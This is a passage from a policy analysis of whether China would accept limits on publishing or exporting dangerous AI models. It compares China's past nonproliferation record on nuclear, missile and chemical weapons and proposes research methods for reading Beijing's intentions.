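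Whether China would accept limits negotiated with the United States is uncertain, but the signs are promising. Before the September talks, China demanded joint definitions. This may have been a delaying tactic, but a common list would need such definitions anyway. Sun names AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as shared dangers. But only Bessent has publicly described an exchange of testing methods, and China has no agency with clear authority to judge frontier models.

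Agreeing on the level of danger to allow would be harder than agreeing on the subjects to cover. If the two sides set the limit for hacking at the level of Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 would have narrowly passed, since it did slightly worse in Anthropic's comparison. Its successor probably wouldn't, so Zhipu would have good reason to lobby for a higher limit. Testers have published much less about biology, so until someone ran the tests, Beijing could agree to a strict limit there without declaring that one of its popular models already exceeded it.

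#### A pledge not to publish certain weights

A negotiated agreement with the United States is the only one of the three measures that would directly limit the spread of models. It would also require China to give up the most, because Chinese companies depend on open releases far more than American ones do and Beijing has promised WAICO's members wider access.

China has given no public sign that it would accept such a pledge in general. It let Zhipu publish GLM-5.3, and its draft export rules would automatically license open releases. But there is no record of a refusal either, because Washington doesn't seem to have asked. American policy has been moving away from such limits. In September Bessent said the United States needed more open-source models to counter China's, and Trump's opposition to global rules would make it hard for American negotiators to offer a binding limit. If the talks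 end without a pledge, that won't tell us much about what Beijing would have accepted.

China would be most likely to accept an agreement with the United States that covered only biological and chemical weapons, where the dangerous knowledge has little commercial value. A company could often comply by leaving some material out of the training data, and could still publish the model as usual, so China would give up little business. China would probably also want to take the pledge to the United Nations, so that the agreement didn't look like a private deal between two powers.

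## What China's record on nuclear and other weapons technology suggests

China has faced similar choices over nuclear, chemical and missile technology, and both hopeful and sceptical analysts cite its record. It eventually joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which it had once denounced, and voted at the United Nations to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But it also gave Pakistan the design of a nuclear warhead. China accepted some limits much more readily than others, and whether its record helps predict its position on AI depends on its reasons for doing so.

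### From denouncing the treaty to joining it

In June 1968, shortly before the NPT opened for signature, a commentator in People's Daily called it a "thoroughly unequal treaty" (translated in Peking Review, 1968). The commentator objected that the United States and the Soviet Union could go on making bombs, while other countries would give up the right to build any and accept restrictions even on peaceful nuclear energy. China had already tested its own bomb in 1964. In June 2026, its foreign ministry made a milder version of the same complaint about AI, saying that major countries should not own it.

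China's trade policy matched these views. China didn't oppose new nuclear-armed states in the 1960s and 1970s, and from 1981 it exported nuclear materials without International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *China* (2026). American intelligence analysts concluded in 1983 that China mainly wanted the money. Its leaders had realised in 1979 that they couldn't pay for their modernisation plans, and the State Council, China's cabinet, had told its ministries to start selling surpluses.

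China then changed course gradually. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, the NPT in March 1992. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports. Its 2020 Export Control Law is now the basis for its controls on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office.

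### Why China changed its mind

*Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002) compares two decades of American negotiations with China over nuclear technology and over missiles. The comparison is useful because the same Chinese leaders responded differently to American pressure on the two subjects. China went from rejecting the international rules on nuclear technology to defending them, but on missiles it made a few grudging promises and kept exporting.

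China's nuclear talks with the United States show that a good offer can win non-proliferation commitments from China. The two countries concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress wouldn't let it take effect until the president had certified China's record on non-proliferation. In 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. The following year it tightened its export rules and agreed to stop nuclear cooperation with Iran, which went beyond what the NPT required. President Clinton sent Congress the certification in January 1998.

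Washington relied more on sanctions to limit China's missile exports, and achieved less. China promised in 1991 and 1992 to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of states that coordinate their missile exports, but it interpreted the promise narrowly and continued to help Iran and Pakistan. Medeiros found that many Chinese officials saw such pledges as political favours that depended on how the United States behaved over Taiwan. In April 2001 Beijing openly warned that American arms sales to the island could damage cooperation on non-proliferation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2001). A promise to Washington about AI could become linked to chip controls in the same way.

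Beijing also joined non-proliferation agreements partly to repair its image abroad after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. This motive helps explain when China joined the NPT. It explains less about China's missile exports to Iran and Pakistan, which also hurt its image.

China's view of its own security explains the difference better. By the early 1990s, Chinese officials had come to think that the NPT made China safer. Few thought the same of the MTCR, because they regarded missiles as ordinary weapons that a country could reasonably sell. Medeiros concludes that such convictions mattered more than China's diplomatic priorities or its ability to enforce the rules. This conclusion is more persuasive because Medeiros was mainly studying American influence and might have been expected to give Washington most of the credit.

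These convictions came partly from specialists. Chinese scientists, officers and academics began meeting American arms control experts in the 1980s, and they later helped persuade their government that limits on nuclear exports served China's interests. Some of them also helped write and carry out the new rules. Their influence is a reason to take the Tsinghua essays on AI misuse seriously, even though no ministry has adopted the essays' proposals.

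The last explanation is that China wanted the status of a recognised nuclear power. China is one of the five countries the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a bomb before 1 January 1967. It had to promise not to help other countries get the bomb, but it kept its own weapons, and the safeguards it accepted on its civil reactors were voluntary. According to the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), China now sees the five as sharing a responsibility to uphold the treaty. Yet China could have claimed this status about two decades earlier, so status can't be the whole explanation.

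### Supplier clubs and rules for everyone

Beijing used to criticise the Nuclear Suppliers Group and three other export-control groups as cartels for protecting the West's technological lead (Arms Control Association, *China's Export Controls*). China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 26 January 2004 (Kerr and Boese, *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*), and the group's members approved the application that May (Lucas, *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

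China also applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 2004, according to the Arms Control Association and a Chinese white paper republished by China Daily (2005). The members couldn't agree on the application that October, and in 2005 they chose not to take it up again because they doubted China would enforce its rules. China's absence from the MTCR therefore doesn't show that it refuses to join such groups.

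China has even copied the rules of export control groups it doesn't belong to. Its 2002 list of controlled missile technology was almost identical to that of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and its biological list was identical to that of the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological exports. The October 2026 draft on AI likewise copied the US compute threshold. China can evidently adopt a foreign technical standard while criticising the countries that wrote it.

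China objects more consistently to using force to enforce non-proliferation. The Congressional Research Service (2005) notes that China stayed out of the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort to intercept suspicious shipments. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), from the University of Maryland, describes China as constructive towards cooperative non-proliferation efforts but critical of coercive ones.

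| Agreement or group | China's position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Joined in 1984 | Arms Control Association |
| NPT | Joined in March 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state | Congressional Research Service |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed in 1993 and ratified in 1997 | Carnegie Endowment |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed in September 1996 but has not ratified | State Council Information Office |
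| Zangger Committee (nuclear exports) | Joined in October 1997 | China Daily |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Entered in 2004 | Lucas |
| MTCR | Applied in 2004 but remains outside; has agreed to follow the guidelines | Congressional Research Service |
| Australia Group | Keeps in contact but is not a member | State Council Information Office |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods) | Keeps in contact but is not a member | State Council Information Office |
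| Proliferation Security Initiative | Has not joined | Congressional Research Service |

#### Resolution 1540

China voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which passed by 15 votes to none on 28 April 2004 (voting record in UN Security Council, *Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)*, 2004). The resolution forbids states to help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to tighten their domestic and export controls so that terrorists can't obtain the materials or technology.

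China was reportedly the hardest of the council's permanent members to persuade. According to a report by the Arms Control Association, China objected to the word "interdiction" in early drafts because it doubted that countries could legally stop suspicious ships, and Washington removed the word. China later told the UN in a national report, published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that it supported "strict implementation" of the resolution.

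China could support Resolution 1540 while distrusting supplier clubs because the resolution applies to every country and doesn't let a few decide which others may buy technology. It also came from the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. The resolution requires governments to control what their own companies sell, even to customers who may be innocent. China's diplomatic statements on AI haven't gone that far. If negotiators wanted China to prevent the public release of model weights that could help someone make a biological weapon, they could present the request as an extension of a duty China already accepts.

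### The dispute over Pakistan

In the mid-1980s China gave Pakistan the design of a 25-kiloton nuclear warhead, along with test data. Investigators learned of this while examining the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. China hadn't yet joined the NPT, so the transfer didn't violate the treaty. But in the 1990s Pakistan also obtained Chinese short-range M-11 missiles and ring magnets for centrifuges that enrich uranium.

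The United States and China also disagree about nuclear power stations. China has built four civil reactors at Chashma in Pakistan and is building a fifth. The rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group forbid such projects in countries without IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and Pakistan is one of those countries. The United States accepts the first two reactors because China signed the contracts before it joined the group. China agreed to build the second in May 2004, the month the group approved its application. The United States considers the later reactors a breach of China's commitments.

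The United States also made an exception for a friendly country when it agreed in July 2005 to give civilian nuclear assistance to India. Like Pakistan, India had nuclear weapons and was outside the NPT. The Arms Control Association warned at the time that the agreement would make it harder to oppose Chinese sales to Pakistan.

American officials say that the Chinese government no longer takes part directly in nuclear proliferation or in transfers of complete missile systems, but they still accuse Chinese companies and individuals of proliferation. Washington imposed sanctions on Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's missile programme in October 2023 and in April and September 2024. In April 2026 the State Department called entities in China Iran's main source for a range of missile equipment. Most of the evidence comes from the US government, which is not a neutral source, but it has made similar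 accusations under presidents of both parties.

It isn't clear how much Beijing knows about this trade. Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist at Brown University, thinks some of it may be illicit or take place without the government's approval, according to Defense Priorities' *China's missile, nuclear secrets still spreading despite promises of non-proliferation, report says* (2026). But Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that China hadn't put enough effort into stopping the trade, and that when this continues for 20 years, "over time it becomes a choice".

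The dispute suggests that China might sign a general rule on AI and then seek an exception for a close partner. Pakistan is a founder of WAICO, and the October draft already promises easier exports to WAICO members. China has been stricter about nuclear sales. According to Lucas, it requires nuclear customers to promise peaceful use, accept IAEA safeguards and get its consent before passing the technology to anyone else. MOFCOM hasn't announced any such conditions for WAICO members.

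### The 2021 resolution on peaceful uses

China set out its objections to export controls most fully in a UN resolution, "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security". The text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), affirms the duty to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also objects to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on them.

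One paragraph goes much further, calling for control arrangements to be open to all states and to ensure "that no restrictions are imposed on access" to peaceful technology that developing countries need for sustainable development. Taken literally, this would make it very hard to refuse a sale to any developing country that promised peaceful use. The drafters added that nobody should misuse peaceful cooperation for proliferation, but they didn't explain how a supplier should treat a buyer whose promise it doubts.

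China had 26 co-sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Cuba and Venezuela, all of which later joined WAICO. On 3 November 2021 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions. The debate, summarised in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1*, was mostly about whether the resolution undermined export controls. Switzerland thought the resolution wrongly challenged the legitimacy of those controls. Brazil abstained, noting that the text left out other delegations' proposals to make it more balanced. Singapore voted in favour because it considered the text compatible with strong non-proliferation rules.

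The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). The Chinese government calls this "broad support" in its 2025 white paper, though slightly fewer than half of the states that voted or abstained supported it. The Assembly adopted follow-up resolutions in later sessions.

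At the same committee meeting, China also retaliated against the United States by opposing a resolution that urged states to comply with their non-proliferation commitments. Its delegate supported the basic content but pointed out that Washington had asked countries to vote against China's own draft. The compliance resolution passed by 166 votes to three, with only North Korea and Iran joining China.

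The October 2026 draft controls are in some tension with the principle China promoted in 2021. They would ban exports of some solar manufacturing technology, which a developing country could want for peaceful purposes, though Beijing apparently doesn't consider its own restrictions undue.

### The white paper of November 2025

China published the white paper on 27 November 2025, almost a year before the draft controls. In it, China supports Resolution 1540 and warns that scientific progress gives non-state actors more ways to obtain weapons of mass destruction. China also accuses "a handful of countries" of using non-proliferation as an excuse to cut supply chains and hold back developing countries. It says it keeps in contact with the MTCR, the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, and wants them to remain technical bodies that don't interfere with normal trade.

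The main passage on AI concerns its military use. The government wants humans to keep control of weapons and take final responsibility for them. It says China "takes necessary measures to mitigate proliferation risks" but doesn't say what those measures are. In the same section, it objects to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" and to defining national security too broadly.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs had referred to AI "proliferation" before MOFCOM did in October 2026. Its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) called for measures against the proliferation risks of military AI. Its submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), added that such measures shouldn't hinder innovation or peaceful uses. These earlier references were to military AI, whereas MOFCOM was proposing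 controls on commercial technology.

The white paper doesn't propose restricting who can have civilian AI models, and it doesn't discuss open weights. It comes closest to discussing misuse in the chapter on chemical weapons, where the government says that AI and dual-use chemicals together raise growing security concerns. China has held an international workshop on the subject with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check compliance with the chemical weapons treaty.

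China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is some of the best evidence that it will accept checks on its own industry. By the end of 2024, international inspectors had visited Chinese sites 701 times under the treaty, including 508 visits to civilian industrial facilities. China says it has received more inspections than any other member. It also wants a binding agreement on verification for biological weapons, which are not subject to such inspections.

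### How far the comparison with AI holds

The NPT divided countries by whether they had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967, a fact nobody could change. AI has no agreed dividing line, and any line based on capability would soon be out of date, because a model at the frontier when talks begin may be ordinary by the time governments sign. China also knew when it joined the NPT in 1992 that it would be one of the few states the treaty did not bar from having nuclear weapons. With AI, it might do better to wait, because in a few years its companies may be closer to American companies or ahead of them.

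If negotiators based the rules on who builds leading models today, China would probably qualify alongside the United States. That would appeal to China more than Belfield's chip treaty, which it would have to apply to join. But it would also look like major countries owning AI, which Beijing says it opposes. China has lived with this contradiction in nuclear diplomacy, where it enjoys the rank of a nuclear-weapon state and still presents itself as a champion of developing countries. *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026), a critical commentary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that Beijing echoes those countries' demands for disarmament while it develops new weapons and refuses disarmament talks. If that's right, China's promises to WAICO members may be less of an obstacle to a deal with Washington than they seem.

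The comparison is weakest on verification, because inspectors can't track copies of a model the way they track uranium. They could count advanced chips, but China is still trying to buy or replace foreign chips, whereas it was selling nuclear technology when it accepted limits.

AI also differs from nuclear technology in who owns it. In 1979 the State Council could tell its own ministries to sell nuclear goods, and later to stop. China's leading AI models are built by private companies, many of which depend on open releases to find customers. The trade in missile parts shows that when many firms are involved, Beijing either controls exports poorly or has little wish to control them. Open releases should still be easier to police than missile parts, because nobody can publish a model in secret.

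Chemical weapons may be a better precedent than nuclear ones. The chemical industry has many private owners, and its products have both peaceful and dangerous uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons for everyone, so China didn't have to accept a lower status than other countries or defend a higher one. A similar AI agreement would apply the same rule to OpenAI and Moonshot, such as a ban on publishing any model that could help a beginner make a nerve agent. Inspectors still couldn't find every secret copy of a model, but neither government would have to accept that the other had greater rights.

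China was slow to accept limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. It joined the NPT 28 years after its first nuclear test and 24 years after People's Daily denounced the treaty. Open models trail the best closed AI models by only months, so if the Chinese government changed its mind about AI as slowly as it did about nuclear weapons, it would be far too late to stop the release of today's dangerous capabilities.

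China could move faster to limit the spread of advanced AI if its own experts became convinced of the danger. According to Medeiros, American pressure worked best where Chinese officials already believed that a limit made China safer. If Chinese scientists tested a Chinese model and found that it could help someone make a pathogen, their findings might therefore do more to persuade the government than another round of sanctions.

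## What research would clarify China's position

If Chinese scientists convince their government that some open models are too dangerous to publish, foreigners will probably find out late. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025) describes how party leaders argue in internal (*neibu*) documents and go public only once they have agreed on a position. Outsiders have to infer the earlier debate, and they often read more into a source than it can support.

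### How outsiders read Beijing

The oldest method is to study the official media. Miller explains in *Valedictory* that if the party controls what newspapers print and uses them to carry out policy, a careful reader can infer the policy from what they print. This was easier when there was less to read. China had 188 newspapers in 1980 and 1,906 in 2015, and many of them now choose what to print based on what sells.

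Some analysts count how often a phrase appears in official speeches, but Wang warns against drawing political conclusions from the count in one speech. The party announces decisions in fixed phrases called *tifa*, and officials repeat them word for word to show loyalty. If ten ministries repeat Xi's line about keeping AI under human control, their statements are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

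A change in the wording of a *tifa* can signal a change in policy. In 2013 party leaders changed their description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", and the new word stood for a new economic policy. Many *tifa* deal with two conflicting goals by insisting on both, as the formula on development and security does. Another repetition of that formula would tell us almost nothing about AI exports, but a new version in a major party document might tell us a lot.

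Interviews and leaks get closer to the arguments themselves. Miller cautions that insiders' stories seem credible partly because they include personal detail. Leaks also tend to reveal what officials are discussing, which may differ greatly from what they will decide. In July 2026, for example, the press reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models, while the heads of Chinese labs told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing their model weights. Graylin suggests that the labs hadn't yet been informed, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed models. The two accounts conflict less if, as sources said in a report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the talks were at an early stage and officials planned no enforcement. A company could then have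 heard the idea without feeling any pressure.

### Which sources carry the most authority

*Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (The China Project, 2017) quotes Miller's rule that the authority of an official comment depends on "the place of the issuer in the institutional hierarchy". By that rule, leaders' speeches rank above laws and ministry notices, followed by state media, scholars with official ties and company staff. Documents that the leadership approves collectively, such as five-year plans and Party Congress reports, rank above even a speech by Xi. A Congress report takes about a year to draft and attracts several thousand suggested revisions.

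*Leaders' speeches* set a general direction but rarely decide particular cases. Some newspapers took one line of Xi's Shanghai speech as a decision in favour of open-weight models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, found support for open source in the same speech but also expected it to lead to stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release.

Laws and ministry notices are the best guide to what a company must do, though they reveal less about the leadership's wider aims. A notice has more authority than an official's remarks about it. Hopes that MOFCOM wants to negotiate over AI "proliferation" rest only on such remarks.

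*State media* vary widely in how authoritative they are. *Original Source*, a guide from the American think tank CSIS, calls People's Daily the party's "designated platform" for its official views, and an editorial there represents the views of the Central Committee. The publisher of People's Daily also owns Global Times, Miller's main example of a paper of debatable value. The October headlines that Beijing had "cleared" DeepSeek's models were based on a post by a state broadcaster's commentary account.

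*Scholars with official ties* are harder to assess. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that experts help to inspire and frame Chinese policy. Wang notes, for example, that air force theorists were writing about a "world-class air force" several years before Xi called for a "world-class military". But many academic ideas never influence policy, and a foreign reader can't tell at the time which ones will. In 2024 Creemers inferred the "parameters of China's approach" to new technology from four texts, including a readout of a cabinet meeting and an article by a journalism professor and a master's student. Creemers may well be right, but the article should count for less than the readout.

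*Company staff* have the least authority over policy. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw as a "surprising consensus" with American developers on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that ten of the signatories also contributed to an official standard that uses the same word for safety. That standard requires at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. Singer was writing about developers, so it would be a mistake to treat the pledge as a government commitment.

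Company staff can still be the best witnesses to particular events. If MOFCOM quietly told Moonshot not to publish a model, Moonshot's engineers would know long before any newspaper reported it.

### What 安全 and 可控 promise

Chinese officials often say that AI should be 安全、可靠、可控. The usual English translation is "safe, reliable and controllable", which sounds like a promise to test models and make sure they can be switched off. But 安全 (*anquan*) also means "secure", and 可控 (*kekong*) doesn't specify who should have control. The same words could mean "secure, reliable and under China's control", which would be a promise to depend less on foreign suppliers. An American negotiator could build joint safety tests on the first promise, but the second might only be a reason for China to buy Huawei chips.

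The second meaning has a long history. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 review of Chinese institutions similar to the British and American AI safety institutes, cites Sheehan's finding that the party has mainly used the phrase for national security and sovereign control over AI. TC260's 2024 safety standard fits that usage. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the drafters added a clause requiring companies to assess the security of their hardware supply chain, which has little to do with whether a chatbot helps someone make a virus.

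The first meaning is becoming more common. The Chinese law professor Hong Yanqing explained the phrase in China Daily as guarding against runaway AI that could threaten human survival. Paul Triolo thinks *anquan* is starting to cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control as well as social stability. But Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still described it as security and control of information.

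The slogan is weak evidence by itself because people use it with both meanings. *AI Safety in China #20* interpreted a senior official's use of it as a sign of concern about losing control of AI. The official may have had that concern, but someone worried only about foreign chips could have written the same words.

Test results have the same problem. FlagEval, a Chinese testing platform, has a "safety and values" category that covers both help with cyberattacks and slander of the Communist Party. A good score could mean that a model is harmless, politically compliant or both. When China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two named none and praised the government's work instead. That answer counted as safe under the sample questions published to accompany the official standard.

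If MOFCOM announced that every open release must be 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"), this could mean that companies have to filter political content, use Chinese chips, keep their best weights in China, or test whether their models help people make pathogens. Researchers should therefore check what such a rule requires companies to do. The term 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control") is less ambiguous, so it is more useful to search for.

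### Tracking licences and open releases

The new export rules offer the best chance to see how Beijing treats actual models. Researchers could list every Chinese model that meets one of the draft's thresholds and record when its developer announced it and released the weights, and what the company said about registration. Listed companies are especially useful because they may disclose registration to investors, as MiniMax did in Hong Kong.

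The developers of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro each published the weights within about two weeks of announcing the model, which provides a rough baseline. The registration rule was already in force for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If that wait grew to three months for models that are good at hacking or biology but not for others, it would suggest that officials were reviewing dangerous abilities.

The main obstacle is that refusals may leave no trace. A company that expects a refusal might never apply, or might say that it kept the model closed for business reasons. Only a few such models also appear each year, so one unusual case could distort the findings.

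Other public records could help. The Council on Geostrategy (2022), a British think tank, describes how researchers used satellite images, shipping data, company registers and social media to document Chinese oil shipments to North Korea. It also recommends government tenders and job advertisements as sources. If MOFCOM began hiring biologists or paying laboratories to test models, it would probably be preparing to judge how dangerous the models are. Advertisements for more customs lawyers would suggest a narrower interest in trade.

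### Comparing drafts with final texts

Changes between drafts show which ideas survive once officials have to turn them into rules. For example, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that an early draft of TC260's safety standard for generative AI listed biological weapons and deception by AI as "long-term risks", but that the committee left out the whole warning when it drafted a more authoritative national standard in May 2024. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of that draft, found that it dealt mainly with content the party objects to. The final version added much more detail on matters such as personal data and copyright, but CSET doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts.

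Four months after the May draft, the committee discussed biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control in its voluntary safety framework. It seems to have been willing to warn companies about these dangers before it was willing to write them into a national standard. Researchers need to read both documents to see this difference, because the May draft alone could suggest that the committee had stopped worrying about weapons.

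Researchers should make the same comparison as soon as the ministries finish the export catalogue. For each AI item, two people could independently record whether the final text covers more or fewer recipients, and whether the change concerns danger or secrecy. The most informative addition would be an item on models that help people make biological weapons. Researchers can't learn from a comparison who asked for a change, so they would also need to talk to the lawyers and companies that MOFCOM consulted.

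### Interviews and unofficial dialogues

Singer and colleagues studied the AI safety network CnAISDA using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents. They concluded that the government probably backed the network mainly to gain a part in global discussions. A researcher who had interviewed only the network's worried experts might have mistaken their motives for the government's.

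Unofficial dialogues also attract people who already care about the subject. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together mostly Chinese and Western experts, had produced three joint statements by October 2024. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the Beijing statement set red lines against AI systems that copy themselves or deceive regulators. These are serious commitments for scientists to endorse, but they cover how AI behaves and don't address who may have it.

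Future interviews should include more people who deal with export controls, such as compliance staff at AI companies, trade lawyers, cloud salespeople and former MOFCOM officials. Asking them what happened to a particular export license application would be more useful than asking what China thinks about AI risk. Researchers could also interview the same people every six months, since a change in one person's answers is easier to interpret than a difference between two people's answers.

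This research will be difficult. Wang notes that foreigners have lost access to archives and policy institutions under Xi, and that a 2021 law sharply limits what data people may send abroad. Interviewees could get into serious trouble for discussing an unpublished decision, so researchers might have to leave out the details that would make their findings easiest to check.

### Counting denials separately from condemnations

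Siddiqui and colleagues have already shown that researchers can code official documents systematically, but their Chinese and American passages came from different mixes of sources. Of the 241 Chinese passages, 115 came from companies and only 82 from the party or the government, while 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch. The study therefore partly compares what Chinese companies say with what the American government says. The researchers also collected the documents in April 2024 and didn't calculate a formal measure of how often their coders agreed.

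A new study could examine the narrower question of who would lose access to what. Working from the Chinese originals, coders would sort each passage on misuse or the spread of AI into one of five groups.

- It condemns misuse without restricting anyone.
- It asks developers to make a model safer for everybody.
- It keeps technology from foreigners in general.
- It keeps a dangerous capability from particular users, or from everyone.
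- It opposes restrictions.

The terrorism clause in Xi's 2023 initiative belongs in the first group, TC260's advice on training data in the second, and the proposed ban on exporting malicious-code tools probably in the fourth. The coders shouldn't know who wrote a passage until they have classified it. They should then report the results separately for each level of authority and count a repeated slogan once. Without this separation, warnings from individual scholars can appear to carry the same authority as statements by Xi. MIRI's memo lists both as signals "from China".

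Even a good study of this kind would miss internal documents, so it could show that Beijing hasn't publicly endorsed denial, but not that nobody has proposed it.

### Asking about specific measures

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions, including how to get "buy-in from different actors" for international limits. That question is too broad for a Chinese specialist to answer usefully. A better question is whether Beijing would delay the release of a model that helps a beginner make a virus more contagious if American companies had to do the same.

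Such details seem to matter, since Graylin expects joint work against criminals to get further than proposals about loss of control. Several people in Shanghai also volunteered support for an international safety evaluation standard modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. But these were informal conversations at a conference, and nobody asked everyone the same questions.

A survey could show specialists pairs of proposals and ask which one Beijing would be more likely to accept. The proposals could differ in the capability they restrict (hacking, biology or chemistry), who is denied access (everyone, unverified users or all foreigners), whether the United States accepts the same rule, and whether the agreement goes through the UN. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 versions. If 60 specialists each compared six pairs, every version would appear about 20 times, which would be enough to detect large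 differences, for example if American participation mattered much more than the UN's.

Some specialists would repeat the official line. Asking them to predict the government's behaviour rather than give their own opinion might make it easier for them to be candid. It would also let researchers check the answers later and give more weight to those who predicted well.

### Events that would separate the three views

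The studies would be more useful if researchers wrote down beforehand what each view of Beijing predicts. Otherwise people on every side could claim that the next announcement proved them right.

| Event | If China supports limits | If China refuses limits | If China wants its own controls and is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing refuses an open release | Likely once tests show serious danger, with the danger as the stated reason | Very unlikely | Possible, for secrecy or after milder measures fail |
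| Beijing asks other states to adopt its control list | Likely, probably through the UN | Very unlikely | Unlikely, since much of the list protects Chinese technology |
| A restriction applies fully to WAICO members | Likely for the most dangerous models | Very unlikely | Possible, but with exceptions for close partners |
| China and the United States publish a joint list of dangerous capabilities | Likely, with limits to follow | Possible if it carries no obligations | Possible if each government decides how to use it |

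We would learn the most if China asked other states to limit dangerous capabilities, because a government that only wants to guard its own secrets has little reason to do so. A request that they stop re-exporting Chinese technology would be less informative, since it would only protect China's lead.

If Beijing refused to allow the release of a Chinese model, the decision would get more attention but would be easier to misread. Researchers would need to know why Beijing refused and whether it relented once foreign models had overtaken the Chinese one, which would suggest that the motive was competition. The joint list is the weakest test because it is consistent with all three views.

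It may take years for any of these events to happen, but China's failure to act can be evidence too. Suppose independent testers showed that a Chinese open model could help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen, Chinese experts confirmed the finding, and Beijing still let the developer publish an equally capable successor. It would then be very hard to argue that China supports limits and had only been waiting for proof.
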